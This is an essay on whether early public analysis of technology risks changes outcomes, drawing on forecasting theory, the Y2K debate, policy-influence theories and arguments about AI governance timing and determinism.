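# Can early public writing about technology risks change what happens? Theory, history, experiments and the case of AI

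## What counts as influence, and why it is hard to measure

People often publish their reasoning about a new technology's dangers before anyone has decided what to do about them. Physicists wrote about atomic weapons, chemists about damage to the ozone layer, and programmers about the way computers store dates. A growing number of researchers and campaigners now write warnings, scenarios and draft rules about artificial intelligence (AI), and most of them hope to change how a minister, a regulator or a company board later acts. Whether that hope is reasonable is a question about cause and effect, and answering it requires clearly defined terms.

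*Early analysis* is published reasoning about a technology's risks that appears before the events or decisions that settle how those risks are handled. A *warning* is early analysis claiming that a harm is coming or possible. A *framework* is early analysis that supplies concepts, thresholds, procedures or draft rules for others to use, such as a proposal that developers halt work on an AI system once a specified test shows it has a dangerous ability. A *decisive event* is a decision, discovery or accident after which the main options are much harder to change. Analysis counts as early if it appears before the decisive event, so an essay written forty years before a treaty and a memo written four weeks before it both qualify.

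A *theory of change* is a stated chain of causes from an activity, here writing, to an intended outcome. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), written for the American research organisation RAND, divides the chain into three questions: how a prediction changes what a group expects; how those expectations, together with the group's goals, change what it does; and how its actions change the course of history. Each question covers both the mechanism and the size of the effect. A warning can greatly change what people expect without changing the course of history.

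### Being right, being read, making a difference

Discussions of famous warnings tend to conflate three achievements: being right, being read by decision-makers, and changing the outcome. Only the last is *influence*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the writing, and neither being right nor being read guarantees it.

A writer can influence events even when wrong. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run when its depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent.

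The opposite case, in which a correct analysis reaches someone who could act on it but does not, is more common and leaves fewer traces. For example, Capers Jones, a former IBM manager, recalls in Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history* that people at the company knew "pretty early" about the date fault that alarmed the world in the 1990s. He paid it little attention until then because software had other date problems too.

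It is hard to establish even that a piece of writing was read. Citations are the obvious evidence, but they can mislead. Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit* describes what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", in which a field absorbs an idea so completely that people keep using it but stop crediting whoever thought of it. A search for citations will therefore tend to miss the most successful writing. It can also overstate a report's influence, since an official who has already made up his mind may cite the report only to support the decision.

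### The comparison nobody can observe

To say that a piece of writing had influence is to say that events would have gone differently if its author had kept quiet. People make this kind of claim when they credit the ozone treaty to the chemists who raised the alarm, or blame the atomic bomb partly on the physicist Leo Szilard. No one can observe what would have happened if these scientists had kept quiet, a difficulty known as the counterfactual problem.

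Two rival explanations come up in almost every case. One is that somebody else may have given the same warning anyway, because researchers in a field read the same results and several of them often reach the same worry within a year or two. The other is that events may have forced the same response, because a government can learn from an accident, a lawsuit or a looming deadline what it would have learned from an essay. Even if one of these explanations is right, the author may still have had some influence. If someone else would have published the same warning eighteen months later, the first author gave eighteen months of extra notice, which matters a great deal only if a decisive event falls within that time.

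Explanations given after the event are poor evidence of influence, because people can explain a forecast's apparent effect as easily as its lack of one. Rochberg noticed that financial journalists readily explained price movements by saying that investors had acted on a forecast, and just as readily explained why another forecast had not produced the expected reaction.

Rochberg also saw that experiments are difficult here, because the effect matters most when so many people are involved and the stakes are so high that nobody can reproduce the situation under controlled conditions. Elections recur and produce a great deal of data, whereas early analysis of a new technology usually gets a single trial. Even for elections, the review he relied on of research into opinion polls and early election results found no evidence of a large net effect on the outcome. It found some evidence of several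 small effects and could not rule small ones out.

### Forecasts that change their own odds

Warnings are also usually meant to be *self-altering forecasts*, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of what they predict. Merton described this effect in 1936. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, a reference entry on his essay, illustrates his "self-defeating prediction" with twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation. According to the entry, the warnings helped spur advances in farming that have since made starvation on that scale unlikely. The claim that they helped is itself counterfactual. In 1948 Merton called a self-defeating forecast a "suicidal prophecy", but he discussed it only in a footnote because his subject was the opposite kind, the self-fulfilling prophecy.

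A small example shows what this does to a forecaster's record. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 40% if nobody warns, and that announcing a risk *p* prompts precautions which lower the true risk to

0.4 − 0.5*p*.

The warner correctly calculates a 40% risk and announces it. People take precautions, which lower the true risk to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%. She now looks like an alarmist because her published figure is double the real one, but it was correct for the world without the warning. The warning's influence, as defined above, is the 20 percentage points of risk it removed.

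Could she allow for the reaction in advance? If she announces 20%, people relax a little and the true risk is 30%. If she announces 30%, it is 25%; if 25%, it is 27.5%. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe this infinite regress, in which each corrected forecast provokes a reaction that falsifies it again, as the origin of the belief that correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible. In this example the corrections shrink and close in on one number, the solution of *p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*, which is 0.4/1.5, or about 26.7%. It is the only announcement that comes true. (The shrinking is a convenience of the numbers chosen. If each announced point removed a full point of risk, the corrections would bounce between 40% and zero for ever, although a correct announcement, 20%, would still exist.)

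Such a number exists under fairly general conditions. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a published price forecast could still be correct, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts that year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the argument in a form that can be drawn. The announced figure runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting figure up the side, both from 0 to 1. The outcome that follows an announcement of 0 is a point on the left edge, and the outcome that follows an announcement of 1 is a point on the right edge. Any unbroken line that joins these points inside the square must meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right,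 where the announcement and the outcome are equal.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster may never find the self-consistent number, because she would have to know the whole response, including how far people will believe her. In the example, if readers react half as strongly, the self-consistent announcement moves from 26.7% to 32%. The theorem also assumes that the response has no sudden jumps. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half, in a world where distancing always works. Any forecast above one half then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no correct forecast exists, a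 problem they call the "prophet's dilemma".

Scholars disagree about how often real reactions are that abrupt. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) attributes to Henshel the view that smooth reactions are so unlike social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The objection has some force for technology policy, since a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. But if a forecaster doesn't know how much alarm it would take to pass the law, her estimate of the chance that it passes still changes smoothly with the level of alarm.

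Even if she can find the number, it isn't obvious that she should publish it. Announcing 26.7% results in a 26.7% risk, while announcing 40% results in a 20% risk, so the accurate forecast leaves the risk a third higher. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses the mathematics of prediction to reach the same conclusion, that forecasts that stay valid after publication are always achievable but not always desirable. By the formula, announcing 80% would eliminate the risk entirely. Rochberg gave the reason this would fail in practice: people discount predictions plainly made for their effect, and a reputation for inaccuracy lowers the value of every later prediction.

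The same arithmetic is more worrying when a warning raises the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody speaks, and each percentage point in a public forecast adds half a point, perhaps because rivals who hear of a coming arms race start to arm. If a forecaster announces 40%, the risk becomes 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%. Her forecast is accurate, but announcing it caused half of the risk. Merton remarked that a prophet of this kind will point to what happened and claim to have been right all along.

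Forecasters can avoid this dilemma by stating the condition. "If nobody takes precautions, the risk is 40%" stays true however readers respond. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it names. Their example is climate projections that assign a temperature to each path of emissions. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a public platform to forecast AI crises, recommends the same phrasing, partly because the public soon stops trusting a platform whose predictions repeatedly seem to fail. The wording has to be honest, though. Rochberg observed that "if A isn't done, then B will happen" is often shorthand for a much weaker claim, such as that B will become more likely, or that B will probably happen whatever anyone does.

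Conditional warnings also make influence harder to measure later. Once people have taken precautions, nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the warning can be neither confirmed nor refuted. Whether the disaster happens is also weak evidence of how likely it was. A disaster with a true risk of 40% fails to happen six times in ten, and one with a true risk of 20% fails to happen eight times in ten, so a single quiet outcome barely distinguishes them. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, makes a similar point about a market that gives one side an 85% chance before the other side wins. The market may have been wrong, or its forecast may have made the favored side complacent and motivated the other, and it is often impossible to tell which.

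### The year-2000 problem

The best-known quiet outcome is 1 January 2000. Early computer records stored the year as two digits, a format copied from punched cards, where space was scarce, so software might read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls 1990s fears of power cuts, dry taps, vanished bank records and aircraft failing in flight. Preparations cost around US$300 billion, and faults that surfaced afterwards cost a few billion more, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Little went wrong when the date came. By 6 January, Rankin (2000) reported in the newspaper column *Rankin On Thursday* that people were claiming the bug had never existed and computer consultants had invented the scare.

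The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* describes two interpretations of the absence of breakdowns when the year 2000 began. Advocates of the repairs take it as evidence that the work was effective, while sceptics take it as evidence that the work was a waste. No breakdowns would be expected under either interpretation, so their absence can't show which is right.

That requires other evidence. The people who made the repairs defend them. Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international consulting teams on the problem, reports that engineers found and corrected many thousands of date faults in commercial systems. For General Motors in Europe alone, Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar to house its consultants. A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety writers, quotes the passage under a title that implies the repairs worked, *Y2K successful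 practice for AI alignment*. Thomas's account is good evidence that the faults were real, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done if left alone. A fault that misdates an invoice and one that shuts down a power station each count as one fault, and Thomas had a professional stake in the work.

The leading sceptic is the Australian economist John Quiggin, who had mocked the scare in print in 1999 and so had a position to defend. His main argument, in *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), is that Australia spent $12 billion while countries that did almost nothing came through unharmed. South Korea and Russia are the usual examples. In a journal article of the same year, *The Y2K scare*, he judges most of the worldwide spending to have been unproductive or at least misdirected.

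This comparison is the closest thing the case has to a control group, and it deserves more weight than the quiet night does. It is imperfect, because a country with fewer computers in its power grid faced less risk, and a software company that fixed its product for American customers could ship the same version to South Korea. But the first explanation doesn't fit South Korea well, and the second, if true, means that much of the local spending elsewhere was also unnecessary.

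The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years later, describes a thirty-page American report that claimed success for the repair programme but still concluded that small businesses would have done best to "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then mending it. Perhaps large systems had real faults and a good deal of the checking everywhere else was needless. That would fit both the hangar full of consultants and the calm in Seoul, though it is a guess. Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how grave the problem was or what the alternatives would have cost, and hardly anyone has changed their mind since.

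A second counterfactual, which gets much less attention, is how many of the repairs firms would have made without the public alarm. Engineers already knew about the fault. The Australian Treasury, which was calmer than most at the time, pointed out that firms could plan around this disruption because, unlike most, its timing was known precisely. A fixed deadline and a few early failures might have led firms to do much of the work anyway. In that case, the public warnings had little influence, even if the repairs prevented a disaster. If the sceptics are right about the repairs, the warnings may have had an enormous but almost entirely wasteful influence.

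### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method gets round all of these difficulties, but the methods fail in different places, which is the reason for using several.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which effects are possible, and under what conditions | How large they are, or how often the conditions hold |
| Single historical cases | The order of events and the route a warning took; that a decision came before the writing and so owed it nothing | What would have happened without the warning, or whether the case is typical |
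| Surveys of many cases | How often action followed warnings, and what the successful ones had in common | Cause; the number of warnings that everyone has forgotten |
| Experiments | That a text changes its readers' beliefs or choices, against a real comparison group | Whether the change lasts, or reaches the few people who make the decision |
| Document tracing | That a phrase, threshold or procedure passed from a publication into a policy, and when | Whether the policy would have contained something equivalent anyway; ideas that people use without credit |
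| Testimony | What insiders remember reading, and the reasons they give for acting | Whether memory is accurate, or free of the wish to claim or deny credit |

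## Theories of how and when public analysis influences decisions

People who publish early analysis usually have in mind some way it could influence decisions, even if they never state it. Social scientists have described several. Officials may use a finding directly, or ideas may slowly change how they see a problem. A crisis may lead them to adopt an old proposal. A network of experts may win the trust of several governments, or a text may draw people and money into a field that later becomes influential. These processes take different lengths of time and leave different kinds of evidence, so finding no evidence of one doesn't rule out the others.

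### Direct use of a finding

In the simplest account, an official facing a choice reads a relevant study and chooses differently because of its findings. Carol Weiss's *Evaluation for Decisions* describes disappointment as common among evaluators, who expect their data to shape what officials do. In the 1960s the US government asked Weiss, later a professor at Harvard, to evaluate a "War on Poverty" programme. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back.

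Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven things people can mean when they say that policymakers use research. Direct use to solve a problem needs what she called an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances", and AcaWiki's summary of the article lists eight of them. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that turns at least partly on information, and a clear idea of which information is missing. The research must supply that information in terms that fit the choice, reach a clear and well-supported result, arrive while officials are still deciding, and be understandable without offending strong political interests. Suppose each condition holds four times in five, independently of the rest. All eight then hold together 0.8⁸ of the time, or about 17%. (Real conditions aren't independent, since an official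 who has defined her decision well probably also knows what information she lacks.)

It is hard to make analysis fit a particular decision. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) gives the example of a study of a large sample of schools. The study may explain much of the variation between schools but still not help someone choose for one district, because that choice also depends on the district's population and how competent its administration is.

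If direct use happened, the decision should follow soon after publication, match the specific finding, and differ from what the same officials had drafted before they read it. Weiss's list also includes tactical use, in which agencies use research to deflect criticism or to borrow a well-known researcher's prestige, and political use, in which people who have already taken sides cite findings to support their position. Political use can still change the outcome if a study helps the people citing it win a vote they would otherwise have lost, even though it didn't change their minds.

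### Ideas that change how officials see a problem

Weiss thought that research more often influences decisions slowly, through a process she called "enlightenment" in a 1977 article. Researchers publish concepts and general claims, which journalists, advisers and teachers repeat until officials describe their own problems in those terms. Years later, some options seem natural to those officials and others seem odd. This can happen even if researchers and officials share no goals. Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research and policy, takes from the article that officials use research mainly to orient themselves to a problem, and she judges this far more common than direct use. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, published in 2025, could have this effect if officials ignored its recommendations but began to picture AI development as the scenario describes it.

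If the enlightenment theory is right, new categories or questions from the research should appear in speeches, budget headings and committee instructions, first in offices whose staff read the research and only later elsewhere. It would be evidence against the theory if officials had used this vocabulary before the researchers did, or if it spread just as fast through offices where nobody had read the research. If the vocabulary changed while budgets and rules stayed the same, that would also be evidence against the theory as an account of influence on outcomes.

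A lack of citations can't refute the enlightenment theory, because people stop citing the source of an idea once it is widely accepted, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". An author whose work had no visible effect can therefore always claim that it enlightened somebody. Weiss herself found the theory a little too comforting, since it suggests that truth will triumph without special effort. False generalisations spread by the same route as true ones, and sensational findings crowd out important ones. Research also tends to complicate a subject, so advocates of almost any policy can find research that supports them. A vivid but mistaken warning about AI would presumably spread at least as well as a dull, correct one.

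### Proposals that wait for a crisis

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how health and transport issues gained and lost attention in Washington, largely by interviewing the people involved. He described three mostly independent streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists draft and revise, and the politics of elections, public mood and changes of government. A *policy window* is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, making action possible. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open unexpectedly after a disaster. They close once attention shifts or the government can claim to have done something.

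Early writing matters here because drafting a proposal takes longer than a policy window stays open. Someone works out a proposal before there is any demand for it. Other specialists criticise it, revise it and get used to it, which Kingdon called "softening up". Then an event makes the problem urgent, and officials with weeks to act take what is ready. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, writing that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". If he was right, a proposal can go almost unread for twenty years and still influence decisions, so a small readership before the crisis is poor evidence of failure.

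The best evidence for this pathway is a document that predates the crisis and whose particular features reappear in the measure adopted afterwards. Arbitrary features are stronger evidence than sensible ones. Several officials drafting in a hurry might each decide that dangerous products need a licence, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd numerical threshold by chance. Friedman's own record shows how ambiguous sensible features are. He argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and the main Western economies adopted them in 1973, after the fixed-rate system had broken down. His proposal was certainly available, but governments that could no longer defend fixed rates had few other options. It would count against this pathway if officials wrote their response from scratch, or if they had a ready proposal when an opportunity for action arose and adopted something that contradicted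 it.

Some AI researchers plan explicitly for such windows. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes much of the work in its field as preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create lasting institutions that shape later decisions. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts that work into clarifying the problem, identifying options and prescribing policy. It finds more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. By Friedman's reasoning, this gap is worrying, though campaigners and researchers disagree about whether AI policy lacks ideas or only the political will to adopt them.

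### Networks of trusted experts

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard account of *epistemic communities*, networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence, and a policy aim. Governments that face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their interests lie, so they ask experts. If the experts in several countries belong to the same network, their governments hear similar advice, members take posts in ministries and on delegations, and national policies converge. Publication matters even if ministers read none of it, because it is how members of the network reach agreement and earn their standing.

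Governments with members of the network in official posts should therefore act earlier and go further than similar governments without them. Haas reported this kind of pattern in the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where governments backed stronger measures if ecologists had gained influence within them. But a government that already wants cleaner water is more likely to appoint ecologists, so that preference could explain both the appointments and the stronger measures. Cases where governments received the same advice but simply followed the interests of their own industries would count against the theory.

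AI has many experts but no single community in Haas's sense, because the people who advise governments disagree about what causes what. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI systems far more capable than people would disempower or wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen believes more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute is concerned with technology that harms marginalised people now, and with the right to refuse it. A minister who consulted all three would get incompatible advice and could choose whichever she preferred.

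### Recruiting people and money

A text can also influence decisions by changing what a few readers do. One might change career, or a donor might fund a research group. People who enter the field this way train others, and years later one of them may draft a law or advise a chief executive. By then the original text may be obsolete. Evidence of this influence includes career histories, grant records and people's accounts of how they came to the subject.

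The main difficulty is knowing whether the same people would have joined the field anyway. A student who already cared about the subject and had friends in it may name one book as her reason, because a book makes a better story than a gradual drift. A field can also grow for years without changing a decision, and recruits can use what they learn in ways the author would have opposed, including building the technology faster.

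### How AI researchers expect to have influence

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) combined several of these routes into a strategy for his field. Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI at the time, called it a "two stage asset-decision model". In the first stage, researchers build assets: technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections those advisers will need. In the second stage, someone such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state makes an important decision and draws on whatever assets exist by then.

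Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing the research. On the "product model", its value lies in written answers to specific questions, which suits a well-defined task such as developing a vaccine. On the "field-building model", most of the value lies in the people that the research trains, tests, connects and gives authority to. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product. For technical AI safety, he thinks the product counts for more, though still less than half. He gives no calculation for either figure, and as the head of a research group he has an obvious reason to value what such groups produce besides papers. He thinks AI governance may still work best if research is judged on its merits, which is how governments award science grants even though they justify the spending by the trained people and new businesses it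 produces.

Dafoe's historical example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their political consequences, which helped Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need some form of global control. But what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have foreseen in 1913, including Soviet espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities of a few officials. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the most serious American plan, needed the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly caused it to fail, and Bernard Baruch, who had to present it, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail,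 but that planning will produce people who can write a better one when it is needed.

The example shows how little an early blueprint could have settled, but it gives less reason to rely on well-placed experts. Bush and Oppenheimer had both the knowledge and the access, and international control still failed. Dafoe also allows that written answers become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer and requires a written solution, so by his own reasoning the 80% should shrink as governments start to draft rules. It would count against his model if decision-makers at the crucial moment turned to people from outside the field, or had access to its experts and ignored them.

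Dafoe later left GovAI for the AI company Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had already been advising DeepMind's leaders informally. He said that from inside the company he could better understand the decisions they faced and advise more of the people making them.

Forethought, a small research group that started in mid-2024, has chosen to stay further from decision-makers. It studies how the world should handle a rapid transition to AI far more capable than people, including questions that most politicians would still find too strange to discuss. Its founders plan to publish mainly on their website and in research papers, for AI specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and to leave direct work with policymakers to others. This plan adds a step, in which a specialist reads the paper and passes on a usable version. That step makes strange ideas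 easier to absorb, but it also hides where they came from. To trace them, an investigator would have to search the specialists' memos, and much of that writing never becomes public. *Advanced AI Governance* notes that a significant portion of the key work in the field is unpublished.

### The case that writing makes little difference

All of these theories assume that decisions could go more than one way. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) largely deny this about technology in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay they wrote for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine, to a first approximation, which technologies humanity develops, in what order and how, and that any barriers people put up only cause delay.

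Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, who thought multiple discovery was normal in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. They see the same pattern in AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that the computing power to train a model as capable as GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

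They also list controls that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

Barnett and colleagues address two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that a country can easily restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job at nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when the technology offers quick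 and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they think AI fits this description because machines could in principle do any task.

Their essay is about inventions, but the reasoning extends easily to warnings. If several people make the same discovery at once, several people will also worry about it at once. On this view, governments adopt safety rules that burden them little and drop those that would let a rival get ahead. Analysts who happened to recommend what governments already had reason to do get the credit afterwards, and the rest are forgotten. If this is right, countries with similar incentives should regulate alike whatever their experts write, and rules should lapse once they become a heavy burden. Evidence against this view would include two similar countries that chose differently because they had heard different advice, or a country that gave up a large and immediate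 advantage with no substitute in sight.

### Replies to the determinists

*Technocalvinism*, by Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago, answers the essay point by point. Drago observes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and that the Incas domesticated llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a machine for calculating the movements of the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. A society can evidently have what it needs for an invention and leave it unused for a very long time.

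These cases also reveal a problem with lists of simultaneous inventions, which leave out everything that was feasible but never built. The cases weaken what Barnett and colleagues say about AI less, because every AI company has rivals working on the same thing, while the Aztecs faced no threat from a neighbour with carts.

Drago also objects that the theory can't be tested. The essay first claims that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, then limits the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. If the only evidence that a technology was decisive is that nobody managed to stop it, no case could disprove the theory. The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do give criteria that someone could apply in advance: the technology must offer a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. But they don't say how quick or how overwhelming,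 and they exempt cloning on the grounds that its advantages would arrive too slowly.

Renewable energy is the most useful of Drago's examples for judging early analysis. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. People noticed that burning them was warming the planet, governments and investors paid for alternatives that weren't yet competitive, and the subsidies helped those alternatives eventually become competitive on cost. So even if incentives determine outcomes, policy can change incentives, and warnings may change policy. Climate warnings may not explain all of the funding, though, because governments also wanted to depend less on imported oil.

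Other critics dispute less of the theory. *Human agency at stake*, a post on LessWrong, reports a reply that accepts a form of determinism but holds that accidents of history still send technological development down different paths. *Water Above the Ocean* is by a self-described technological determinist who finds determinism alarming because governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour would have little reason to treat them well.

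Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and that only forgoing it entirely seems to be beyond human control. This concession matters more here than any of the counterexamples, because most AI frameworks involve no more than delay or regulation, in the form of tests, reports, safeguards or a pause until some condition is met. A writer who secured one of these would have influenced how the risks were handled, even if the technology was bound to arrive.

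Claims that a technology is inevitable can be self-altering forecasts. Officials who believe that nothing can stop a technology have little reason to try, and their inaction then seems to confirm the belief. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that deterministic stories, including those that warn of catastrophe, narrow the range of policies that governments treat as viable. They cite earlier research that found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable. Their own study examines only one text from each camp, so it can show how the claims are framed but not whether any government dropped an option because of them.

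The Mechanize essay ends with a recruitment notice. Drago remarks that people who truly thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to act. This criticism isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can hasten the outcome, and they want it sooner.

### The right moment to write

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, industries, laws and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British Royal Commission of the 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem.

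AI makes the early half of Collingridge's dilemma especially hard. *Radical Optionality* describes AI governance as decision-making under extreme uncertainty, about systems whose abilities may at first be unknown even to their creators. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct later. Writers of frameworks do something similar when they require a company to adopt a safeguard if a test reveals a certain ability. The company can agree while doing so still demands little, and wait for evidence of whether the danger is real. But somebody still has to guess early which abilities to test for.

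In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord used the dilemma to advise on which work to do first. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) His reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that the danger came from something else, that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord found it plausible that such specific research has less than a tenth of the expected value when done early that it would have if done later.

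Against this he set four reasons for starting early:

- *Course setting*: a correction to the direction of a whole effort is worth more the sooner it comes.
- *Self-improvement*: a skill or a better-run organisation pays off in every year that follows.
- *Growth*: money earns returns and recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thought an early hour spent on building a movement could well yield a hundred hours later.
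- *Serial depth*: some research has stages that people must finish one after another, and adding more researchers at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of at most a couple of years. Overall, he advised spending the following decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or keeps supporters interested. Such research helps the field more than it helps solve the problem. Dafoe reached much the same position six years later by a different argument.

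An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose an analyst has 100 hours to work now. If she drafts detailed rules for a kind of AI system that doesn't exist yet, and there is a 20% chance that they will still be relevant when someone needs them, her work is worth an expected 0.2 × 100 = 20 hours of the same work done later. If she instead writes an introduction to the subject, and there is a 20% chance that it recruits someone who works on it for 2,000 hours, the expected gain is 0.2 × 2,000 = 400 hours, twenty times as much.

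The figure of 400 hours is right only if the recruit would otherwise have done nothing. If the recruit was 90% likely to join anyway, the introduction's expected contribution is a tenth of that, or 40 hours. This reduces its advantage from twentyfold to twofold, and at 95% the advantage disappears. Nobody can observe that probability, and people who run fellowships or write popular introductions have an incentive to guess low.

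The date of the decisive event matters as well. If a recruit could give only 200 hours before it, recruitment is worth at most 40 hours, or 4 if the person was 90% likely to join anyway. The detailed rules are also more likely to stay relevant when the event is close, because the analyst can see more clearly what they have to cover. If that likelihood rises to 60%, the rules are worth 60 hours, which is more than the maximum for recruitment.

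Ord's advice suited the forecasts of its time. He cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. That left about 25 to 35 years. By the time Forethought announced itself, its founders thought AI might well be doing most AI research and development within two to eight years. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about the date is itself a reason to hurry, and that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work and give priority to the risks that might come early.

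### Whether to plan for the earliest date

Many people in AI safety go further and plan mainly for the shortest plausible timelines, because they think few others are preparing for them and the danger is greatest if AI arrives suddenly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. *Leverage* here means how much good a person could expect to do if a given scenario came true, regardless of how likely it is.

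A person's leverage in preventing an AI takeover is the amount by which they reduce its probability multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Advocates of short timelines usually consider only the reduction in probability. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it more likely that a few people seize power. Reducing the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

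Longer timelines also give groups concerned about AI risk more time to grow. Forethought estimates that one of them, the effective altruism community, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would leave it with two to six times the resources. But governments and other funders would also have had those years to take up the problem, so each additional person would matter less.

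Forethought concludes that the AI timeline people should plan for depends on their role. Researchers and policy specialists who can start work at once may do most good by assuming short timelines, whereas donors, who need time to find good uses for large sums, should plan for the middle of the range. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover probably have most leverage if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. Forethought calls the piece a rough note, and its figures depend on contestable political judgements, such as rating the 2045 scenario lowest largely because China and other authoritarian governments would by then have more control over the future.

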